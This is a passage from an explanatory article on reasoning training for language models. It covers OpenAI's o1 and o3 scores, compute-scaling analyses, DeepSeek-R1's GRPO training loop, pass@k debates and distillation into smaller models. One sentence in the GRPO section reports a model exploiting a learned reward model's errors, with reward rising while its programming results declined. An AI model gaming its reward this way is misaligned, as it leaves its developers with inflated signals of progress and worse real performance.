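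However, their preparation is itself brief reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the result could equally mean that a small model needs only a little reasoning training to get most of the benefit. The scores before preparation also came from other groups' papers, which used different test conditions, and this may be why the trained Llama's score fell. The largest Qwen models had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers limited each answer to 3,072 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about large models that reason for much longer.

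Some models kept their lead after the equal fine-tuning, even though the token limit probably held them back more than most. These were versions of Qwen2.5-Math that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1 model.

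## The first reasoning models: from GPT-4o to o1 and o3

Small models limited to short answers provide little evidence about reasoning training at full scale. The first public results at that scale came in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train both to reason at length. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares them with GPT-4o, which had no such training.

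### Scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

With one answer per question, o1 scored 65 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on AIME and 27 points higher on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI also had o1 answer each AIME problem 1,000 times and used a learned scoring function to pick the best answer, which raised its score to 93%. That took about 1,000 times the inference compute, so the 93% isn't comparable with a score another model gets from one answer per problem.

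Two of the published numbers look wrong. The text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME, which matches neither figure in the table. The second is o1-preview's voted GPQA score of 78.3%. OpenAI also lists GPQA scores by subject, which are consistent with a test of 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. Weighting the subject scores by these counts reproduces the other five overall scores to within 0.3 points, but gives 74.2% for o1-preview's vote. The lower figure is more plausible because the higher one would put o1-preview ahead of o1.

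In December, *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that an updated o1 scored 79.2% on AIME and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond. It listed o1-preview at 42.0% on AIME, which differs by 2.6 points from OpenAI's earlier report. The updated o1 used 60% fewer reasoning tokens per request than o1-preview on average, so its large lead on AIME probably doesn't come just from writing more, although OpenAI did not give token counts for AIME.

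The next model, o3, has two sets of scores. When OpenAI previewed it in December 2024, it scored 96.7% on AIME 2024, or one wrong answer, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. The released version scored lower on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's public results table, *simple-evals*, lists 78.6% at low reasoning effort, 82.8% at the default setting and 83.4% at high.

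RankedAGI's *o3*, a third-party score page, lists the released model at 91.6% on AIME 2024. This figure needs some caution because the page also lists the preview's GPQA score under the released model's date. A later OpenAI chart shows o3 scoring 95.2% on AIME 2024 with tools. Running programs makes AIME considerably easier, and OpenAI advises against comparing scores with and without tools.

### The base model under o1 and o3

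The difference in scores between GPT-4o and o1 measures the effect of reasoning training only if both come from the same base model. OpenAI has not published which models share a base. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the family tree as secret and offers a best guess. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1, but considers it a real possibility that o3's predecessor was GPT-4.1, a newer model.

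One argument that GPT-4o is o3's base model relies on knowledge cut-offs, the dates at which models' knowledge ends. An online essay, *What is o3's base model?*, points out that o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, has the same cut-off as GPT-4o and o1, in late 2023. But o3-mini may not share a base with the full o3, for which RankedAGI lists a cut-off of June 2024.

The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline model. In OpenAI's table, GPT-4.1 scores 66.3% on GPQA Diamond, and o3 at its default setting scores 16.5 points higher. The three versions of GPT-4o score between 46.0% and 53.1%, 30 to 37 points below o3. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 ranges from 23 to 30 points, depending on the GPT-4o version.

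### OpenAI's charts of training and inference compute

OpenAI published two charts with o1 that plot its accuracy on AIME, with one answer per problem, against compute on a logarithmic axis. One varies the compute used for o1's reasoning training, and the other varies the compute o1 uses on each problem when answering. Accuracy rises in a roughly straight line in both charts.

The original charts had no numbers on the compute axes. Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that a later version marks relative amounts and that each axis spans a factor of about 100. We therefore know how accuracy responds to a proportional increase in compute, but not the absolute number of FLOP at any point on either line.

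A third chart, from the o3 launch video, extends the training line. It shows checkpoints of o1 over three tenfold increases in training compute and o3 over a fourth, so the finished o3 had about ten times o1's training compute. By Ord's reading, AIME accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over the whole range.

The presenters did not say what they counted as training compute. Epoch AI concludes that the compute axis almost certainly covers only reasoning training. The first o1 checkpoint is plotted at a ten-thousandth of o3's compute yet scores about 25%, which would be very unlikely for a model with so little training in total. If the axis included pretraining, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 on top of barely started pretraining runs.

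Longer thinking also accounts for some of o3's lead over o1. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning at inference. OpenAI found that o3 still outperformed o1 at equal cost and response time, so longer thinking can't explain the whole lead.

### Equal gains from training and from longer thinking

Both of o1's lines are straight, but the training line is roughly half as steep as the inference line. Ord reads the inference line as rising from about 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute, or 30 points per tenfold increase. The training line rises from about 33% to 66% over the same factor, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

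To see what this means for equal gains, write accuracy in the straight part of the range as

A = k + s_R log R + s_T log T

where R is reasoning-training compute, T is inference compute per question, s_R and s_T are the two slopes, and k is a constant. Multiplying R by r adds s_R log r to accuracy, and multiplying T by t adds s_T log t. The two gains are equal when

r = t^(s_T / s_R)

If the inference line is exactly twice as steep, r = t². Thinking 10 times as long then has the same effect as 100 times the reasoning training. Ten times the reasoning training has the same effect as thinking √10, or about 3.2, times as long.

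Small errors in reading the charts change the result a lot, because the ratio of the slopes is an exponent. With slopes of 30 and 16.5, the ratio is 1.8, and 100 times the thinking is equivalent to about 4,300 times the training instead of 10,000. The o3 chart gives a slope of 15.5 points per tenfold increase in training, which makes the factor about 7,400.

Ord checked the relationship on another OpenAI chart, which plots accuracy against tokens. Since o3 had ten times o1's reasoning training, it should need about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which is roughly what the chart shows. He finds the same threefold reduction from o3 to GPT-5. This would fit the relationship if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reasoning training, but OpenAI has not published a figure for that.

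Longer thinking also raised scores at about the same rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of AIME, and for many of OpenAI's models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Ord acknowledges that some models' scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly on some exams.

A developer also pays for training once, but for inference with every answer. If reasoning training grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. Getting the same gain by tripling the length of answers would triple the cost of every answer. But once reasoning training uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord argued in November 2025 that leading developers were close to that point and that reinforcement learning would soon stop producing gains for little extra compute.

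He also converted the result into pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates treat 100 times the training compute as equivalent to about 1,000 times the inference compute. With r = t², matching that increase in training compute would take 1,000², or a million, times the reasoning training. This conversion is the weakest part of the argument, because one of the two estimates comes from programs that play board games, and using a slope ratio of 1.8 instead of 2 cuts the million by about three-quarters.

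Readers objected to Ord online that reinforcement learning also raises the score at which longer thinking stops helping, so a model without it might not reach o1's score however long it ran. OpenAI's scores give this some support. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only 4 points, whereas using 64 times the compute on o1's inference line corresponds to a gain of about 54 points. The comparison puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, though, because voting is a weak way to use compute and added only 9 points for o1. Ord agreed that training makes longer thinking useful, but argued that a developer then has to pay for the longer thinking to get most of the benefit.

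Another reply concerned why the training line is shallower. Ord had pointed out that reinforcement learning provides far less information per FLOP than pretraining. But a constant disadvantage would shift the line sideways without changing its slope, so efficiency must fall as training continues. This could happen because answers get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps n, total compute grows as n², so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If accuracy rises with log n, its slope against log compute is then half what it would be with answers of constant length.

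If o1's answers did lengthen in this way, the training chart already includes some benefit from longer thinking, so the effect of training at a fixed answer length is even smaller. But the slope could improve. The same reader expected developers to control the length of answers and to spend more on better practice problems as compute became expensive.

### Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain

Ord compares reasoning training with longer thinking. Epoch AI instead estimates the compute-equivalent gain, or how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fits an S-curve to the scores and pretraining compute of models from one family, such as the GPT series, and finds the compute C′ at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score A*. With chance level c, position a and steepness b, that is

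log C′ = (1/b) [ln((A* − c) / (1 − A*)) − a]

The last step is to divide C′ by the training compute of the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart.

For GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond, the result is about 9 times the compute, but it depends strongly on how steep the curve is. OpenAI's single-answer scores are 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1. Suppose GPT-4o lies exactly on an S-curve with a 25% chance level. If the curve gains 20 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 is equivalent to 25 times the compute. If it gains 40 points, the improvement is equivalent to only 5 times.

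Epoch AI repeated the calculation for other exams, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for other models, o1-preview and o3. The estimated factors range from 1 to 100 and center on about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. A factor of 10 is similar to many earlier post-training gains, but it appears on a wider range of exams.

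These estimates are uncertain because the base models are uncertain. If o3 was built on GPT-4.1, comparing it with GPT-4o counts improvements from pretraining as gains from reasoning training. The last step of the calculation also uses GPT-4o's compute but not its score, so if GPT-4o scores higher than the curve predicts for its compute, the difference is counted as a gain from reasoning.

Another problem is that developers improved their pretraining methods while increasing compute, so the curve probably rises too steeply, which makes C′ and the estimate too low. Epoch AI warns that this may make its own estimates too small. Leaked exam questions could also have contaminated the data.

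Apart from OpenAI's models, Epoch AI could make an estimate only for Anthropic's Claude family. Epoch AI had too little data to fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, no compute estimates for Gemini, and no clear reasoning model for Llama.

The pretraining run corresponding to C′ might also be impossible. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4, a large model from 2025. Developers could add synthetic text, but accuracy might then follow a different curve. This problem makes the estimates near 100 more doubtful than those near 10.

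### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

o1 had extra training and also wrote longer answers than GPT-4o, so comparing their scores doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows them to be separated, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off as an upgraded version of that earlier model, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't settle it.

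Going from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off gives one compute-equivalent gain, G_train. Going from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking on gives a larger one, G_total. Dividing the second by the first gives the contribution of extended thinking:

G_think = G_total / G_train

Epoch AI did this for three thinking budgets and found that training and thinking contributed about equally. The two factors multiply, so if a tenfold gain is split evenly, each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

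The split doesn't fully separate training from inference compute. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At Ord's slope of 30 points per tenfold increase, the extra tokens alone would add 9 to 14 points on AIME. Extended thinking multiplied the newer model's output by another 10 to 20, bringing it to 20 to 60 times the older model's. A larger thinking budget tended to give a larger compute-equivalent gain, so the split also depends on the budgets chosen.

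Ord used the same data and attributed most of the improvement to longer thinking. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different thinking lengths and found that the older model's score was only slightly below it. His conclusion differs from Epoch AI's partly because he compared the models at the same number of tokens, whereas Epoch AI compared them at whatever length each one used. He also measured the gain in exam points rather than in multiples of pretraining compute.

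### Exams that gained little

Reasoning training helped more on some exams than others. In OpenAI's table, o1 and o3 did little better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on several tests. All scores below are without tools.

| Exam | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.1 | 75.7 | 82.8 |
| MMLU | 88.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 90.0 | 89.3 | 92.3 |
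| DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic) | 79.8 | 90.2 | 80.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 40.1 | 42.6 | 49.4 |

MMLU and MGSM left little room for improvement. In OpenAI's September comparison, o1 beat GPT-4o on 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but its overall score was less than 3 points higher. SimpleQA left much more room, yet o1 scored only 2.5 points higher than GPT-4o, probably because thinking longer can't supply a fact that the model never learned. GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning training that probably had more pretraining, scored 62.5% on SimpleQA.

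On GPQA Diamond, o1's single-answer score was 33 points above GPT-4o's in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern for chain-of-thought prompting, which helps most with calculation. But the biology figure is much less certain than the other two, because the test seems to have only 19 biology questions, each worth more than 5 points.

Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on each exam in its collection. Scores were essentially unchanged on about 10% of the exams and rose by more than 5 points on most of the others. Gains were slight on GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photograph, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also found that people did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's on some language tasks.

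This is probably because a program can check a mathematics answer during training but can't easily judge a story. That doesn't explain why several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which scores creative answers to open questions, or why reasoning helped on VPCT, a test that involves images. Most exams in the collection have short, easily verified answers, which suit reasoning training best, so the share of everyday tasks that gain little could be well above 10%.

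## Reinforcement learning on an open base model: DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI has not disclosed o1's base model or the details of its reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with scores similar to o1's, and described its training. R1's base model is also public, so researchers can compare the same pretrained model before and after reasoning training.

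*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as pretraining GPT-3. R1-Zero's only post-training was reinforcement learning. R1 went through several stages of post-training, some of which used worked solutions.

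### The training loop

DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the training program does the following:

1. Put the question into a fixed template that asks for reasoning first and an answer second.
2. Sample a group of answers from the current model.
3. Compare each final answer with the key, and give a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning correctly.)
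4. Score each answer against the group. This score is called the advantage:

   A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

5. Adjust the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If the model gives eight answers and two are correct, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantage of a correct answer is three times as large in magnitude, but there are three times as many wrong answers, so the advantages sum to zero.

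The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets the same credit as a sound one. LaMDA's lucky answer about the penguins, for example, would have received the full reward.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If m of G answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each wrong answer has −√(m/(G − m)). A correct answer therefore counts for more when fewer answers are correct. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, and if seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38.

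If all eight answers are wrong, the average reward is 0, every answer equals the average, and every advantage is 0. The group contains no success to make more likely and nothing to separate one failure from another, so the question teaches the model nothing. The same happens when all eight answers are correct. If each answer has an independent chance p of being correct, the chance of a mixed group is

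1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

For groups of eight, this probability is 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1%. The model therefore learns mostly from questions it can already answer some of the time.

GRPO also limits how far each update can go. It maximizes the group's average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

where ρ is an answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, for example, making a correct answer more than 20% likelier in one round adds nothing further. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving.

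An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward from a partly written answer. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computation. Guo and colleagues add that the reward is especially hard to predict for long reasoning, because the model may later revise what it wrote at first.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards, because a language model can learn to exploit the errors of a trained reward model. This happened in other DeepSeek training that used a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while the language model's results on programming contests got worse.

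DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it needed answers it could check. The questions include 26,000 in mathematics, whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations, and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, plus programming and logic problems. AIME answers are also numbers and GPQA is also multiple-choice, so some of the gain on these exams may come from the kind of practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured.

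### R1-Zero on AIME

At the start of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero answered 15.6% of AIME 2024 questions correctly with one attempt per question. The first version of DeepSeek's paper reported 71.0% at the end of training, and the current version reports 77.9%. Random variation between samples would rarely produce a difference that large, so DeepSeek probably tested a later checkpoint or changed the test conditions. With a majority vote over 64 answers, R1-Zero answered 86.7% correctly, or 26 of the 30 questions, one more than o1 with the same number of votes.

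Accuracy improved most on hard problems. It rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of MATH, while accuracy on levels 1 to 3 reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not depend on length. Presumably answers that included checks of earlier steps were right more often, so the updates made such answers more likely. Words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

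The gain therefore comes from both training and a large increase in inference compute, as o1's did. Extra tokens help much less without the training. On 366 problems from contests held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers used more total tokens than R1 but barely raised the score.

The result also depended heavily on the base model. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models' answers became repetitive as they got longer. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps, about 31 points below R1-Zero. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version, so a small model can benefit if its pretraining has prepared it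 for the subject.

V3-Base may have picked up habits of reasoning during pretraining, because its text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Qwen2-Math-7B could not have learned from o1's answers, since Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1 appeared, but reinforcement learning still raised its score.

### From V3 to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

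1. Tune it on thousands of long, readable solutions.
2. Apply reinforcement learning on reasoning questions.
3. Collect about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, add about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and translation, and tune V3-Base on all of them.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, this time for general helpfulness as well as reasoning.

The scores on AIME 2024 after these stages were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero by only 1.9 points on AIME. The extra stages did much more to improve how well the model followed formatting instructions, raising its score on one test from R1-Zero's 46.6% to 83.3%.

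DeepSeek had also built an ordinary chat model, V3, from the same base. The table's AIME score for V3-Base comes from the start of R1-Zero's training.

| Exam | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH (500 problems) | – | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | 87.1% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
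| SimpleQA | 20.1% | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

R1 scored 40.6 points higher than V3 on AIME, 12.4 higher on GPQA Diamond and 2.3 higher on MMLU. The gain on MMLU was smaller partly because V3 had less room to improve there, but the relative reduction in errors was smaller too. R1 made two-thirds fewer errors than V3 on AIME, 30% fewer on GPQA Diamond and 20% fewer on MMLU. Within MMLU, the largest gains were in science and mathematics, much as they were with chain-of-thought prompting.

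V3 is a flawed baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning training. It had its own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek reportedly trained it in part on solutions from an earlier R1-type model. If so, V3's 39.2% on AIME already includes some of the benefit of reasoning training, and the 40.6-point gap understates the effect. The 62-point rise from V3-Base's 15.6% to 77.9% probably overstates it, because a base model with no practice at following the template loses points for reasons that have little to do with mathematics.

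Leaked questions could also distort the comparison. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution, including about six million mathematics texts, but this filter misses paraphrases. On a 15-question AIME exam from 2025, set after V3-Base's training data ended, V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers and R1 averaged 11.3. This gap of 53 percentage points is wider than the gap on the 2024 questions, so leaks are unlikely to account for R1's lead.

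### New ability or better selection

A higher score with one answer can mean that the model now solves problems it could not solve before, or that it more reliably produces solutions it used to find only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by measuring pass@k at large values of k. If each answer to a question has an independent chance p of being correct,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with p = 5% will usually fail with one attempt, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%.

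A trained model can therefore fall behind its base model at large k even though its ordinary score improves. On a two-question exam, for example, a base model with a 5% chance on each question scores 5% with one attempt and 96% with 64. If training raises its chance on the first question to 60% and lowers its chance on the second to zero, its ordinary score rises to 30% but its pass@64 drops to 50%.

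Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other groups had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models always did better with one answer per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model was allowed tens or hundreds of answers. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 answers per problem. Two models trained for strong AIME results led their base models by nearly 30 points with one answer, but fell behind as the number of answers grew.

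On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, whose single-answer score on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's single-answer score remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a small model trained on R1's solutions kept scoring well above its base model as k grew.

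Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which by itself would lower its score at large k. But the gap remained even when the trained model's sampling was made random enough for its answers to be as varied as the base model's.

Such a result is plausible given how GRPO calculates its updates. A question that the model solves once in 100 attempts seldom produces a group with both right and wrong answers, so it contributes little to training. Meanwhile, updates from easier questions keep changing the model, which may stop producing the rare solution.

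DeepSeek's own explanation is surprisingly close to this view. Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve. The long, self-correcting style can also appear before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found correct solutions in that style among 2,048 answers that a base model gave to the hardest AIME problems.

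The models in these experiments were far smaller than R1, with at most 32 billion parameters, and some had little training. One of the programming models was trained for 832 steps, against more than 8,000 for R1-Zero. R1's pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 90.0%, so it solved 27 of the 30 questions at least once in 64 attempts. V3-Base would have to solve more than 27 in 64 attempts to show the same reversal.

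### What success at large k shows

On AIME, a high pass@k is weak evidence of ability, because every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Uniform guessing has a pass@64 of 6%, a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. A model that narrowed the answer to 50 integers and then guessed among them at random would have a pass@256 of 99%.

Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model produced valid solutions to five of six problems, with a seventh too unclear to judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. Lucky guesses thus explain a minority of the successes, although six AIME problems is a very small sample. The curves for programming tasks also crossed,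 and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

If the base model produces a valid solution among 256 answers, training did not have to create that solution. The base model can still score lower on the exam, where there is no answer key to identify the valid solution. A majority vote would select a correct answer that appears 5% of the time only if every wrong answer appeared less often. Training that makes a rare correct answer common therefore raises the exam score, even if the model has learned no new mathematics.

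### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out behaviors the model already has, the rewards may not need to be accurate. Qwen's mathematics models reportedly improved substantially when rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing. With random rewards, a correct answer's advantage is zero on average, so the rewards can't direct the model toward correct answers. Any consistent gain must come from another part of the procedure, possibly the clipping rule, which may favor answers the model already tends to give. That would help a model whose usual approach works well and do little for others.

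Model families also respond differently to correct rewards. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 49.8% to 66.4% on 500 MATH problems, with one answer per problem, but raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only from 9.2% to 12.4%. Llama's pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. Findings from Qwen models alone may therefore be weak evidence about V3-Base, or about reinforcement learning in general.

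### Longer training and harder questions

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would make a model surpass its base model. Cai and colleagues cite the 2025 paper *ProRL* as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can do so. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell as training continued, so extra steps alone are not enough.

Cai and colleagues' own method, from June 2026, targets questions from which the model learns nothing. They sample 256 answers to each training question and record how many attempts the model needs to get one right. They then take a few questions near or beyond its limit, have a stronger model write solutions, and briefly tune the original model on those solutions. After that, some of these questions produce groups containing both right and wrong answers, which ordinary GRPO can learn from. They run this cycle three times.

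Across five models and three exams (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 500 MATH problems), the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points. Some individual scores changed much more under ordinary training, in both directions. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did, so the decline that Yue and colleagues observed is not universal.

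Each cycle of the new method used only 20 to 43 solutions from the stronger model, but these were solutions the model being trained could not produce itself. The method therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's range. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model helps at large k.

The test conditions are also a concern. One of the five models, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of a later R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on the MATH problems before the extra training. DeepSeek measured 55.5% and 92.8% for an earlier model of similar size that it had trained in the same way. Cai and colleagues' set-up may have cut long answers short, in which case part of the gain could come from learning to finish before the cutoff. Some single-answer scores are inconsistent. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH after the new training is 63.9%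 in one table, but another table lists 46.1% and gives 63.9% as the pass@2 score.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided most of these problems by controlling all of the models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then applied GRPO with problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

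On problems of the length seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the training problems. Training on problems that took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were much too easy or too hard brought no such gain.

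Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested school and contest mathematics, which pretraining data cover well, so reinforcement learning had little left to add at large k. Studies that found new abilities mostly used tasks that were rare in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' models are tiny, though, and the new ability is chaining together more of the same operations. If their account is right, much of R1's gain on AIME would come from better selection, because V3-Base had seen a great deal of mathematics. The hardest questions could still include some that V3-Base had no realistic chance of solving.

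## Small models trained on a larger model's reasoning

With R1 finished, DeepSeek could raise the scores of much smaller models without repeating the reinforcement learning on each one. It trained them to reproduce solutions that its large model had already written. Researchers call this distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. A written solution, including its chain of thought, is known as a reasoning trace. DeepSeek's procedure had four steps:

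1. Collect questions whose answers a program or another model can check.
2. Have the teacher write several solutions to each question.
3. Discard the solutions that end in a wrong answer or are hard to read.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining solutions token by token, as in instruction tuning.

A trace gives every token of a solution, so a small model can learn even from questions it would never have solved on its own, unlike in reinforcement learning.

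### R1's six students

DeepSeek trained six public models on the 804,745 examples it had collected for R1's third training stage. Each model was trained for two to three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterward. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the examples' average length as 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. About half the examples are mathematics problems and a quarter are programming tasks. Most of the rest are general tasks such as writing.

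| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 8B student | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
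| 70B student | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70.0% | 86.7% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The reasoning traces came from an R1 checkpoint taken after the first round of reinforcement learning. That checkpoint scored 74.0% on AIME and 70.7% on GPQA Diamond. The 32B student scored 1.4 points lower on AIME and 8.6 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

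The smallest student beat GPT-4o by about 20 points on AIME but trailed it by 16 on GPQA Diamond, where it scored only 9 points above chance. Training on the traces can teach a small model how to work through a contest problem, but the smallest student probably lacks much of the science that GPQA requires. Among the Qwen students, AIME scores rose by 27 points from 1.5B to 7B, 14 points from 7B to 14B, and 3 points from 14B to 32B. Size may not fully explain the shrinking gains, because the two smallest students started from models specialized in mathematics and the other two did not.

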